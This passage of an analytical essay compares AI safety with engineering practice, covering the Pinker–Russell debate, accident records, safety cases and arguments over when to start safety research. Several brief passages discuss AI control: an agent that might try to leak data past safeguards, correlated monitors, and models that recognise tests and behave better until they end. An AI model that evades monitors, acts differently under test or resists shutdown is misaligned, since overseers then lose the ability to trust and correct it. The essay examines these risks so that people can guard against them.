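The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker quoted Russell's bridge remark in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He concluded that if safety is just part of engineering, AI engineers will take care of it without any special warnings. Russell had not intended that conclusion. In an email that the blog Why Evolution Is True published in 2019, Pinker wrote that even his food processor had a safety guard, and he accused Russell of imagining a technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it needed them.

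Pinker and Russell debated this in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker said that nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible. Designers also include brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He thought it would be so moronic to give an untested AI system one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure that he didn't think engineers needed to be warned against it.

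This argument assumes that good engineers routinely include safeguards, and that the people building AI are good engineers in this sense. Russell questioned both assumptions. Safeguards exist, he said, because people point out what could go wrong. For example, someone looks at a reactor design and asks what would happen if the molten sodium in the pipes met the water on the turbine side. It would cause an explosion that could rip off the containment, so the engineers change the design. In Russell's view, a safety culture consists of such conversations. He contrasted this with the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening.

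Russell's evidence about AI developers was an exchange with Yann LeCun, who then worked at Facebook. LeCun had told him that only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it around the world. When Russell asked about choosing what people see by how much they click on it, LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing this years ago because it was the incorrect objective. Facebook had therefore done what LeCun called stupid, although it had noticed and stopped. The catalytic converter on Pinker's own list supports the same point, because it took a law to get cleaner exhausts, unlike brakes, which drivers want.

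Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of the AI community. He favoured anticipating failures and testing systems before use, but he didn't accept that a machine that gives everyone tumours in order to study cancer was among the failures engineers should anticipate, partly because he doubted that superintelligence was a coherent idea. He said that real systems have more than one goal. Russell replied that a machine with a thousand goals would still lack some that mattered, because people only list what they argue about. Nobody lists the colour of the sky, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. If changing something unlisted helps with the listed goals even slightly, a powerful optimiser will tend to change it a great deal.

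Russell has the stronger argument about warnings. If ordinary engineering includes people who describe failures before they happen, then the existence of ordinary engineering can't be a reason for those people to keep quiet. But Pinker is right that engineers need some standard for deciding which failures to consider, since bridge designers don't plan for a direct hit by a meteorite.

### What testing can miss

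Pinker wanted engineers to "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell replied that testing is not good enough even for ordinary computer chips. Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in division, which Russell misremembered as a fault in multiplication. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, found it in 1994 while working on prime numbers. A few entries were missing from a table in the chip, and Intel estimated that this affected about one random division in nine billion. At that rate, a billion random tests would have had only about a one in ten chance of finding the fault. The recall cost Intel $475 million.

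A mathematical proof could have found the Pentium's fault, because everyone agrees what the right answer to a division is. Russell said that checking an AI system that acts in the world would require simulating "the entire world" and every way the system could use it. Proofs about the physical world are possible in simpler cases, and Russell told Quanta Magazine how one might prove that aircraft under the control of an air-traffic program never collide. The engineer makes very conservative assumptions about the aircraft, for example only that they can't accelerate beyond certain limits, and the theorem holds for real aircraft as long as they stay within those limits. Nobody knows how to write down similar limits for all the ways people might respond to a persuasive machine.

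LeCun has used aircraft to argue that researchers can't do AI safety work in advance. In 2023 he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet yet, and engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

Frank Whittle applied for a patent on his turbojet in January 1930, the year LeCun picked, so there was already a design to think about. An engineer who knew steam turbines could have predicted that a blade would eventually break off at high speed and that the casing should catch it. Makers of jet engines now have to show that the casing does this by breaking off a blade on purpose. But the same engineer could not have worked out without testing which alloys would survive the heat. LeCun's argument is therefore good for problems that depend on the details of the machine, but weaker for those that follow from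 its general design. By 2026 researchers also had very capable AI systems to experiment on, so their position was closer to that of engineers testing a working engine than to Whittle's in 1930.

### Nuclear power as a lesson

Russell and Pinker drew opposite lessons from nuclear power in their 2020 debate. Russell said that nuclear power could have given the world cheap, reliable electricity, as it has in France, but that Chernobyl had shrunk the industry by a factor of ten or more. In his words, "we didn't get the benefits, because we didn't pay enough attention to the risks."

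Pinker said the damage came from exaggerated fear. Three Mile Island killed nobody. At Fukushima, he said, people died because of the botched evacuation, not the nuclear accident. Even Chernobyl killed fewer people than burning fossil fuels kills every day. In his view, the catastrophe was that other countries didn't follow France in adopting nuclear power, because doing so would have helped the climate a lot.

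Both accounts need correcting. The world's reactors generate more electricity now than in 1986, so Russell's factor of ten can't refer to output. The figure is about right for new construction, which fell from more than 40 reactors started in 1976 to a few a year in the 1990s. But much of that fall came before Chernobyl. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors even before Three Mile Island in 1979, because building costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

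Pinker's comparison depends on which deaths one counts. The explosion at Chernobyl and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people. In 2005 a group of UN agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die as a result. Estimates of deaths from fossil fuel air pollution range from around a million a year, or roughly 3,000 a day, to several times that. So he is clearly right if one counts only the immediate deaths, but the eventual deaths may equal those from a day or so of burning fossil fuels.

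The two lessons are compatible, because an industry can neglect a risk, have an accident, and then face a public reaction out of proportion to the harm. Russell and Pinker disagree instead about whether it helps to discuss the worst cases beforehand. Chernobyl is good evidence that it helps when engineers do so. Tests in 1983 on another reactor of the same type had shown that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the power, but the operators at Chernobyl never got a proper warning. Pinker, however, was concerned about frightening the public, and Chernobyl is not evidence that this helps.

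Later in the debate Russell said that Japan's nuclear industry was sophisticated and cared about safety, yet it still had Fukushima. He thought there was a case that completely safe nuclear power, though possible in theory, is "beyond our capabilities", and that countries such as Germany were reasonable to give it up. This fits badly with his own lesson, because if it is true, paying more attention to the risks would not have saved the benefits. The corresponding conclusion about AI would be that some systems should not be built at all.

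### What the accident record says

Pinker's argument depends on how engineers really behave, and bridges and aircraft provide a long record of it.

| Failure | Deaths | Cause | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay Bridge, Scotland, December 1879 | 59 known, perhaps 75 | No proper allowance for wind, and poor ironwork | A British rule that railway bridges must withstand a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot |
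| Quebec Bridge, Canada, August 1907 | 75 | Steel struts buckled under a weight that the designers had underestimated | A government board of engineers for the replacement, and tests on large steel struts |
| Tacoma Narrows Bridge, United States, November 1940 | None, apart from a dog | A light, narrow deck twisted itself apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour | Wind-tunnel tests for long suspension bridges |
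| Comet airliner, January and April 1954 | 56 in two crashes | Repeated pressurisation cracked the metal of the cabin | Fatigue tests on a separate, complete airframe, and structures that can survive a crack |
| Boeing 737 MAX, October 2018 and March 2019 | 346 in two crashes | Software relying on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down | Software that compares two sensors, new pilot training, and a stricter US law on certifying aircraft |

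These were the work of experienced engineers. Queen Victoria had knighted Thomas Bouch, who designed the Tay Bridge, six months before it fell. The dangers were also already known to science. Railway engineers had studied metal fatigue since the 1840s, when train axles kept breaking. Wind had destroyed several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but by the 1930s designers had stopped worrying about it.

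In most of these cases somebody had the relevant knowledge, but it either didn't reach the people who needed it or didn't persuade them. At Quebec, engineers noticed the struts bending weeks before the collapse. On the last day, the consulting engineer in New York telegraphed the bridge company's office in Pennsylvania to add no more load, but nobody passed the order to the men on the bridge. After the first 737 MAX crash, the US regulator estimated that without a fix the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

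Long-term research on AI can reduce risk only if builders use the results. The record suggests that builders often fail to use research results, even in fields with a long tradition of safety.

The Comet airliner shows that a test can overstate how long a structure will last. De Havilland pressurised a section of the Comet's cabin more than 16,000 times before it failed, far more than an airliner would need. Two Comets broke up after about 1,290 and 900 flights. Engineers had earlier loaded the test section to twice its working pressure to check its strength. This had stretched the metal around the places where cracks would start, which made the section more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft it represented.

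Barto's picture of civil engineers is also a little flattering. *Iron Rings, Doctor Honoris Causa Raoul Bott, Carl Herz* (2010) contrasts bridges with paper clips. A designer can make dozens of paper clips to see what works, but people who build new kinds of bridge are very cautious because they need the public's confidence. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, however, stayed open while engineers at the University of Washington tested a model to find out how to stop it bouncing. It had bounced from the day it opened, and for four months people paid the toll to enjoy the ride. The engineers had just worked out possible remedies when the bridge fell.

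In *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977), the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker found that major bridge disasters had occurred roughly thirty years apart: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and Milford Haven in 1970. They argued that designers are careful with a new type of bridge at first. As each one succeeds, they build the next longer or lighter, until some effect that hardly mattered in the early bridges brings one down. By then the engineers who knew the original assumptions may have retired.

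Five disasters are weak evidence for a thirty-year pattern, especially since the list leaves out others just as bad, such as the Silver Bridge. The explanation for the disasters is more useful than their dates. A long run of successes doesn't show that the safety margin is large, because each success encourages designers to reduce it a little more. AI developers also build larger versions of designs that worked, and do so every few months.

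### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has the most ambitious safety target of these fields. Regulators expect each kind of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They reached this figure by a simple calculation. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which makes one per ten million hours. The regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic faults, and divided the allowance among them:

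(1/10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Engineers cannot confirm through test flights that a fault occurs less than once in a billion hours. To be 95% confident, they would need about three billion hours without the fault, which would take a single aircraft some 340,000 years. Instead, they reach the target by using redundant parts and multiplying their failure probabilities. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The software on the 737 MAX used one sensor at a time, so there was no second failure probability to multiply by.

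Flying has still become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022 it was one for every 13.7 million, a rate about 39 times lower, even though those years include both 737 MAX crashes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, says in 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* that he is a little more optimistic about AI partly because planes don't crash. Their safety record shows that people can run a complicated and dangerous technology with very few disasters. But it took decades to get there, and many of the lessons came from crashes.

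### When a failure is final

After the Comet crashes, which killed everyone on board, investigators recovered wreckage from the sea off Elba, put another Comet in a tank of water and pressurised it until the cabin burst. They published what they found, and other manufacturers used it to change their designs.

If all serious AI failures are like this, then LeCun and Pinker are largely right about method, and companies should release systems gradually, report what goes wrong, investigate it and fix it. Long-term research could still protect people who would otherwise be harmed during that learning, but it would have to compete with other ways of helping people. Learning the cause of a failure can also take more than one accident. British Comets went back into service ten weeks after the first crash with dozens of modifications, none of which dealt with the real cause, and the second aircraft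 was lost about two weeks later.

Some failures may not allow a second attempt, even if they are less extreme than human extinction. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, can't take back the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. Engineers have to find failures of this kind by analysis, or by studying smaller failures that resemble them. In choosing which ones to examine, they should follow the rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price complains that even well-qualified people forget this when they talk about AI. Even when a danger deserves attention under this rule, studying it may not achieve anything.

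Nuclear engineers have had some success analysing accidents before they happen. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission traced the sequences of faults that could lead to a meltdown. It found that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe break that designers had concentrated on. Four years later, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes melted part of the core at Three Mile Island. However, the analysts had records of how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has data as good for AI systems that don't exist yet.

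*AI Safety* (2024) contains an argument that safety work could make a final failure worse. If a climber is certain to fall eventually, chalk on her hands will help her climb higher and so fall further. It would be kinder to withhold the chalk and let her break an ankle near the ground. Similarly, safety measures might keep an AI system in use while it grows more powerful, so that its eventual failure does more damage.

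The conclusion follows if failure is certain, is worse in more powerful systems, and is delayed by the safety measures. Certainty is a lot to assume, but the argument can still hold without it. Suppose a low fall does 10 units of harm and a high fall does 100. If the climber is sure to have a low fall without chalk, and chalk gives her some chance of reaching the top safely, that chance must be more than 90% for the chalk to reduce her expected harm. A better reply is that the argument counts only against measures that just postpone a failure. Other measures limit the damage, as a rope does for a climber. Examples are a way to shut a system down or a rule against letting it control anything vital.

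### Safety cases for AI

Industries that must guard against their worst accident before it happens often require a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The operator makes the argument and the regulator checks it for flaws. Britain began requiring safety cases from its oil industry after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988.

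*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, outlines a safety case for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak its data. Before the company uses the agent, a team of testers makes the same model try as hard as it can to leak data past the company's safeguards. The safety case then depends on three claims, so anyone who doubts the conclusion can say which claim they doubt. The claims are that the testers drew out the model's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in the test, and that the developers estimated the chance of a leak cautiously from the test results.

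*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Simon Mylius, 2025) applied a method from aviation and other industries to the same imaginary agent. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. For each action, the analyst asks what would happen if someone failed to take it, took it wrongly, or took it too early or too late. Wiener's bottle factory would be an easy case, since its owner could stop production but had no information about the unsold bottles. Mylius found causes of failure that a less systematic analysis might miss, and proposed using the method as a check on tests of what a model can do.

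Companies have begun to make such arguments about systems in use. Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report argued that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe by acting on its own aims was very low but not completely negligible. An aviation regulator would want a numerical estimate of that risk.

Numerical safety margins are the hardest part of engineering practice to transfer to AI. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes a bridge designer who simulates the bridge under many conditions, looks up the strength of the steel, and requires the force on every beam to stay below a third of that strength. This safety factor of three allows for weak steel and mistakes in the simulation. Someone designing an AI system that learns from people has no such table of strengths, and the system and the people change each other in ways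 that are hard to simulate. According to the same paper, society deals with the difficulty of choosing safety factors by placing designers in a safety culture, and AI developers can copy that even without a table of strengths.

Redundancy transfers to AI better, but only up to a point. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, recommends that AI developers use redundancy and specify tolerances, meaning how far a part may depart from its design. A developer might use one model to monitor another. But if each misses one attack in a hundred, together they will miss one in ten thousand only if their misses are independent, and two models with similar training may well miss the same attacks. Testing is also less reliable than it is for bridges, because a language model, unlike a steel beam, may recognise a test and behave better until it is over.

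Safety cases can also fail because of people rather than calculations, as the Quebec Bridge did. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

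Even a good safety case covers only part of what Russell and colleagues asked for in 2015. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that treating AI safety as a branch of engineering leaves out some projects that also aim to prevent harm. For example, a safety case might show that a customer-service system won't leak bank details, but not whether a town is better off after the system replaces its call centre.

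## The objection that it is too early

In 2015, several prominent researchers thought that work on the dangers of AI that could outthink people should wait, because nobody had a design for such a system. Engineers write a safety case for a machine that exists or has at least been designed. Most of these researchers accepted that the danger might become real one day.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known version of the objection comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that people might be dying of pollution in Martian cities hundreds of years from now, but that working on the problem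 today isn't productive.

Ng claimed both that the danger is very far off and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. He thought it was far off because programs for translating between English and Chinese had been trained on more text than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He inferred that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". The programs did learn inefficiently, but an inefficient learner can still become good with enough text and computing power. Translation programs later did so, while still training on far more text than any person reads.

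The claim about usefulness is harder to answer. Ng said, "I don't know how to productively work on that." This would be a good reason to do something else even if AI were only 30 years away. In the forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), people argued about how seriously he meant it. One commenter thought he was accurately reporting that he saw no problem he could make progress on. Another replied that working on Martian overpopulation would be absurd, so the comparison implies that worrying about AI is absurd too. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng repeated the comparison a year later but admitted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about.

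LeCun's comparison with jet engines in 1930 is a version of the same objection. The economist Robin Hanson gave the most careful general statement of it in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He said that people should wait to work on almost any distant problem, because they will know more later and will have more resources if they save them, and that anyone who wants to start early has to show that the problem is an exception. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction, or of founding an academic field to study them. He thought useful work on future problems usually starts from a concrete design.

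One can set the argument out as follows:

1. Useful work on the dangers of a machine depends on knowing how it works and how people will use it.
2. Nobody will know these things about very capable AI until it is close.
3. Effort saved now will be available later, when it will achieve more.

So researchers should wait.

The third premise is true of money in a bank, but less true of people. A researcher who spends her thirties designing better advertisements can't save those years for AI safety work in her fifties. The first premise is true of only some work, and much of the disagreement about timing is about how much.

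Hanson himself said the argument would fail if human-level AI arrived all at once, at a moment nobody could predict, because people would then have to prepare early or not at all. If it took two centuries on average but was equally likely to appear in any year, the chance for next year would be half a per cent, which Hanson called "pretty high". He thought such a sudden arrival unlikely because innovation mostly comes in small steps. The speed of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly after 1800, and in every academic field the most cited papers account for a small part of all citations. If AI progresses in the same way, people will have warning before it reaches human level.

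Citations are a poor measure of this because they count how often academics use a paper, not how much it improves a machine. A bigger problem is that smooth progress can also be fast. Locomotive engineers had decades between one doubling of speed and the next. If AI improved by a similar amount in five years, everyone would see it coming, but a research field that takes fifteen years to build still wouldn't be ready in time.

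### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to find out how distant the experts thought superintelligence was. In March 2016, AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers it has honoured for long and significant contributions. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 fellows who replied:

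| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted 92.5% of the fellows as disagreeing with Bostrom's warnings. Some respondents were more sceptical than the options allowed, including one quoted by BioEdge who wrote "Centuries most likely".

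Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni's results agreed with Bostrom's own survey. More than half of the leading researchers in Bostrom's survey had also given dates over 25 years away for an even chance of human-level AI, which should come before superintelligence. Russell had been one of Etzioni's 80 respondents and had answered "more than 25 years".

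The results are compatible because the two surveys asked different questions. The median researcher in Bostrom's group of highly cited authors gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. Someone with those beliefs would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Etzioni asked for a single best guess, so the answers can't show whether a respondent considered early arrival impossible or gave it a 20% chance, and that is most of what one needs to know to decide whether to prepare.

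Etzioni also didn't ask whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom did, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. Both samples were small, though. Bostrom got replies from 29 of the 100 highly cited researchers and Etzioni from 80 of the 193 fellows, and people who care about a subject may be more likely to answer questions about it.

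Dafoe and Russell's more important reply doesn't depend on any survey. They asked whether we should ignore catastrophic risks because most experts think they are more than 25 years away. By that reasoning, they wrote, we should ignore climate change as well. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a distant date is reason enough to ignore a risk, but it is a weaker argument for starting now. Delay makes climate change worse, because the carbon dioxide from this year's cars will still be warming the planet in 2060. Putting off AI research for a decade does harm only if the research turns out to need that decade.

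In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He didn't address the point about climate change, and said "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements.

### Waiting for warning signs

Etzioni didn't think that the question should wait for ever. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over a period of 50 or 100 years or more. In 2020 he proposed a way to decide when to act, in an article that *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces in full with objections between the paragraphs. Coal miners used to take canaries underground because the birds collapsed from poisonous gas before the miners did. Etzioni suggested four canaries for AI:

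- a program that works out for itself what it needs to learn, as a teenager does who decides to practise parallel parking
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people
- AI doctors that can interview patients and deal with complications, as well as read scans
- a voice assistant that can hold a substantial conversation on a rich topic

He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on bag because it was too large, and asked what to do, but Alexa couldn't answer. He wrote that once one of the canaries collapsed, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

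This proposal is more serious than the comparison with Mars, because Etzioni names the evidence that would change his mind. It works if the time between the warning and the danger is longer than the time people need to prepare, but he estimated neither. His critic agreed that AI able to do a doctor's whole job would be a sign that human-level AI was close, and objected to waiting for it for that very reason. Writing as covid-19 began to spread, the critic compared Etzioni's plan with refusing to fund the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency, until a local epidemic appears. Such an agency needs trained staff and working laboratories before an epidemic starts.

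An off-switch is simple to build, as Etzioni might point out, but in 2020 nobody had shown how to make sure that a very capable system would let people use it. In expecting "ample time", he assumes that the research will be easy, and trying some of it is one way to find out.

Warning signs can also be ambiguous. The trophy question is an example of a Winograd schema, a sentence with a pronoun that readers need some knowledge of the world to interpret. A commenter on the reply noted that the language model GPT-2 had already raised the best score on such questions from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. Another doubted that even a human score would mean much, since a program can become good at one format of question without understanding the world. People may argue for years over whether a sign has appeared, and companies selling the system will have a reason to argue that it hasn't.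 Etzioni's fourth sign, the substantial conversation, appeared within three years.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) tried to make the choice of warning signs less arbitrary. They asked experts which abilities AI still lacked and had them diagram which abilities would make others possible. An ability that leads to many others is a good canary, or warning sign, because several more may soon follow it. Choosing signs this way improves the warning, but people still need to have something prepared for when it comes.

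### The asteroid and the air supply

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, Russell answered Ng with two comparisons, one of them to an asteroid strike. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work on it. When to start depends on how long the solution will take, which people can't say in advance, as well as on when the danger arrives. Russell didn't think superintelligence was imminent, and wrote in Scientific American that there were probably decades in which to plan.

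The point about preparation time is correct. Suppose that preparation takes 20 years, and that someone in 2015 gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2045. Starting work immediately leaves a 10% chance of being too late, and waiting until 2025 raises it to 25%. One has to weigh those extra 15 percentage points of risk against what people would learn in the meantime.

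The comparison with an asteroid is weaker than it looks, because nobody in 2015 knew which way to push AI. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path and roughly its size, and they know that a gentle early push can deflect it as far as a violent late one. On a simple calculation that ignores the details of its orbit, changing its speed by one centimetre per second moves it about 300 kilometres off course in a year, so shifting it by the radius of the Earth takes about 20 years. A fairer comparison is with astronomers who search the sky without knowing of any asteroid that will hit us. It is still sensible for them to build telescopes early, even though they can't deflect anything yet.

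In Ng's comparison, worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds silly partly because nobody is sending billions of people there, whereas governments and companies are already spending heavily on making AI more capable. Russell thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat when they arrived. TIME recounts another comparison from *Human Compatible*, in which aliens email to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

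Overpopulation on Mars depends on things nobody can know yet, such as how Martian farms will work and how many children the settlers will want. But anyone sent there will need oxygen, so engineers can work on supplying it long before they know the shape of the spacecraft. In 2021 a NASA experiment on Mars made oxygen from the planet's carbon dioxide, although no rocket could yet take a person there. Ng is right about AI problems that depend on unknown details, but Russell is right about those that researchers can work on without them. Wiener's problem, that people give a machine a purpose they don't really want, seems closer to the need for oxygen, since it arises for any machine that pursues a purpose someone gave it.

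### The Collingridge dilemma

Ng says people know too little to act early, and Russell fears that they will be able to do too little if they wait. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston argued that both problems affect technology in general. The critic Evgeny Morozov quotes Collingridge's summary in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

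*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars worked and where they went, but they couldn't have predicted smog or the effect of lead in petrol. Today those effects are well known, but cars are hard to change because whole suburbs are out of walking distance of a shop. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that people who benefit from a technology as it is will resist changes to it. A company whose customers rely on an AI model every day has a similar reason to dislike hearing that the design is unsafe.

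Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to predict the consequences of a new technology, so he concentrated on keeping it easy to change. His main advice was to prefer *corrigible* decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists his other suggestions, which include keeping several technical options open and making a technology less sensitive to error. He also preferred systems made of many small units to a few very large ones. AI researchers later used the same word, and those who work on corrigible machines follow his advice fairly literally, because they try to keep change possible without knowing what will need changing.

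Croy pointed out that being able to correct mistakes costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. That depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge said nobody can predict. Someone in 1908 who couldn't foresee smog couldn't have budgeted for instruments to measure it. Croy concluded that people are seldom completely ignorant of a technology's effects or completely unable to change it. There is usually a period when they can predict some effects and still change course, and he proposed using it to develop a variety of designs, including some that are easy to correct.

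Leaded petrol shows that people can learn of a technology's dangers before they depend on it, which counts against Ng, but also that this knowledge does little good if nobody with power acts on it. The fuel went on sale in 1923. In 1925, when few cars depended on it, Alice Hamilton and other medical experts warned at a conference called by the US Surgeon General that it could poison the public. Sales went ahead, and the last country to stop selling it for cars did so in 2021.

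### Which work to do first

If early research is worth something but later research is worth more, people have to decide how to divide their effort over time. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord took up this problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, published in July 2014, six months before the open letter. He concedes much of the case against early research. He writes that people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone might spend a decade on making self-improving AI safe and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

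Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. He describes four reasons for this:

- *Course setting*: if a movement is training the wrong specialists, finding out sooner saves more of their careers.
- *Self-improvement*: a student gets more use out of a degree at 22 than at 60.
- *Growth*: an hour spent early on persuading others to join might produce a hundred extra hours of work later.
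- *Serial depth*: some research has to happen in order, as builders have to finish one storey before they start the next, and a hundred extra researchers can't do all the stages at once.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew needed at most a couple of years' lead time. He advised spending the next decade mainly on finding the right direction and building up people and money, and leaving most specific research until later. He estimated that 25 to 35 years remained, based on Bostrom's survey, in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among the most cited researchers.

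Ord made an exception for early research that helps the later work. Some of it might show whether the danger is credible, and some might earn enough academic respect to attract mainstream researchers. A movement might also find it hard to keep going without results. Ord's position is therefore closer to Hanson's than to that of someone who wants to solve alignment immediately, except that Hanson considered even building a field premature. The two disagree mainly about how far off human-level AI is, which Hanson expected to take a century or several.

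A median date for AI's arrival leaves out the chance that AI comes much sooner, in which case none of the later work will happen. One can treat this as a budget allocation problem.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Researchers have 100 units of effort to spend now or save. With probability p, AI arrives early, before anyone can use the saved units. Otherwise it arrives late, and each saved unit achieves g times as much as a unit spent now, because researchers by then know what the machine looks like. In this example, p is 10% and g is 3.

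Suppose first that returns are linear, so each unit of work does as much good as the one before. A unit spent now is worth 1 no matter when AI arrives. A saved unit is worth 3 if AI is late, which has a 90% chance, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 2.7 on average. Saving a unit is therefore better than spending it now, however many are already saved. With linear returns, the best amount to spend now is zero, and Ng is right.

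Now suppose that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the work does the same amount of good. Going from 10 units to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. If s is the share spent now, one wants the largest value of

p × log(s) + (1 − p) × log(s + g(1 − s))

The first term is the case where AI is early and only the work already done counts. The second is the case where it is late and both kinds count. Setting the derivative to zero gives

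p/s = (1 − p)(g − 1)/(g − (g − 1)s)

and solving for s gives

s = p × g/(g − 1)

capped at 1, since nobody can spend more than the whole budget. With p = 10% and g = 3, the best share is 0.1 × 3/2, or 15%.

| Units spent now | Work done if AI is early | Work done if AI is late | Average value, linear returns | Average value, logarithmic returns (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 270 | minus infinity |
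| 5 | 5 | 290 | 261.5 | 2.286 |
| 15 | 15 | 270 | 244.5 | 2.306 |
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 185 | 2.241 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.000 |

Spending 15 units now gives the early case some preparation instead of none, and takes only a tenth of the late case's 300 units. Spending more than that is not worthwhile. A sixteenth unit would add about 6.7% to the work done in the early case, which has a 10% chance, and take about 0.74% from the late case, which has a 90% chance. Multiplied by their chances, the gain and the loss are almost exactly equal.

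The best share never falls below p, however productive later work becomes, because g/(g − 1) never falls below 1. With Ord's tenfold advantage for later research the best share is 11%, and with a hundredfold advantage it is still just over 10%. Under logarithmic returns, then, the share can fall to zero only if p does, even if researchers will know far more later.

A sceptic could fairly object that using a logarithm guarantees some early spending, because the log of zero is minus infinity and doing no work therefore counts as infinitely bad. Using log(1 + x/k) for x units of work removes the infinity, where k is roughly how much work people can do before the returns begin to fall off. If k is 1, the best amount to spend now is 14 units, hardly different from before. If k is 10, it is six or seven, and once k is above about 18, it is zero again.

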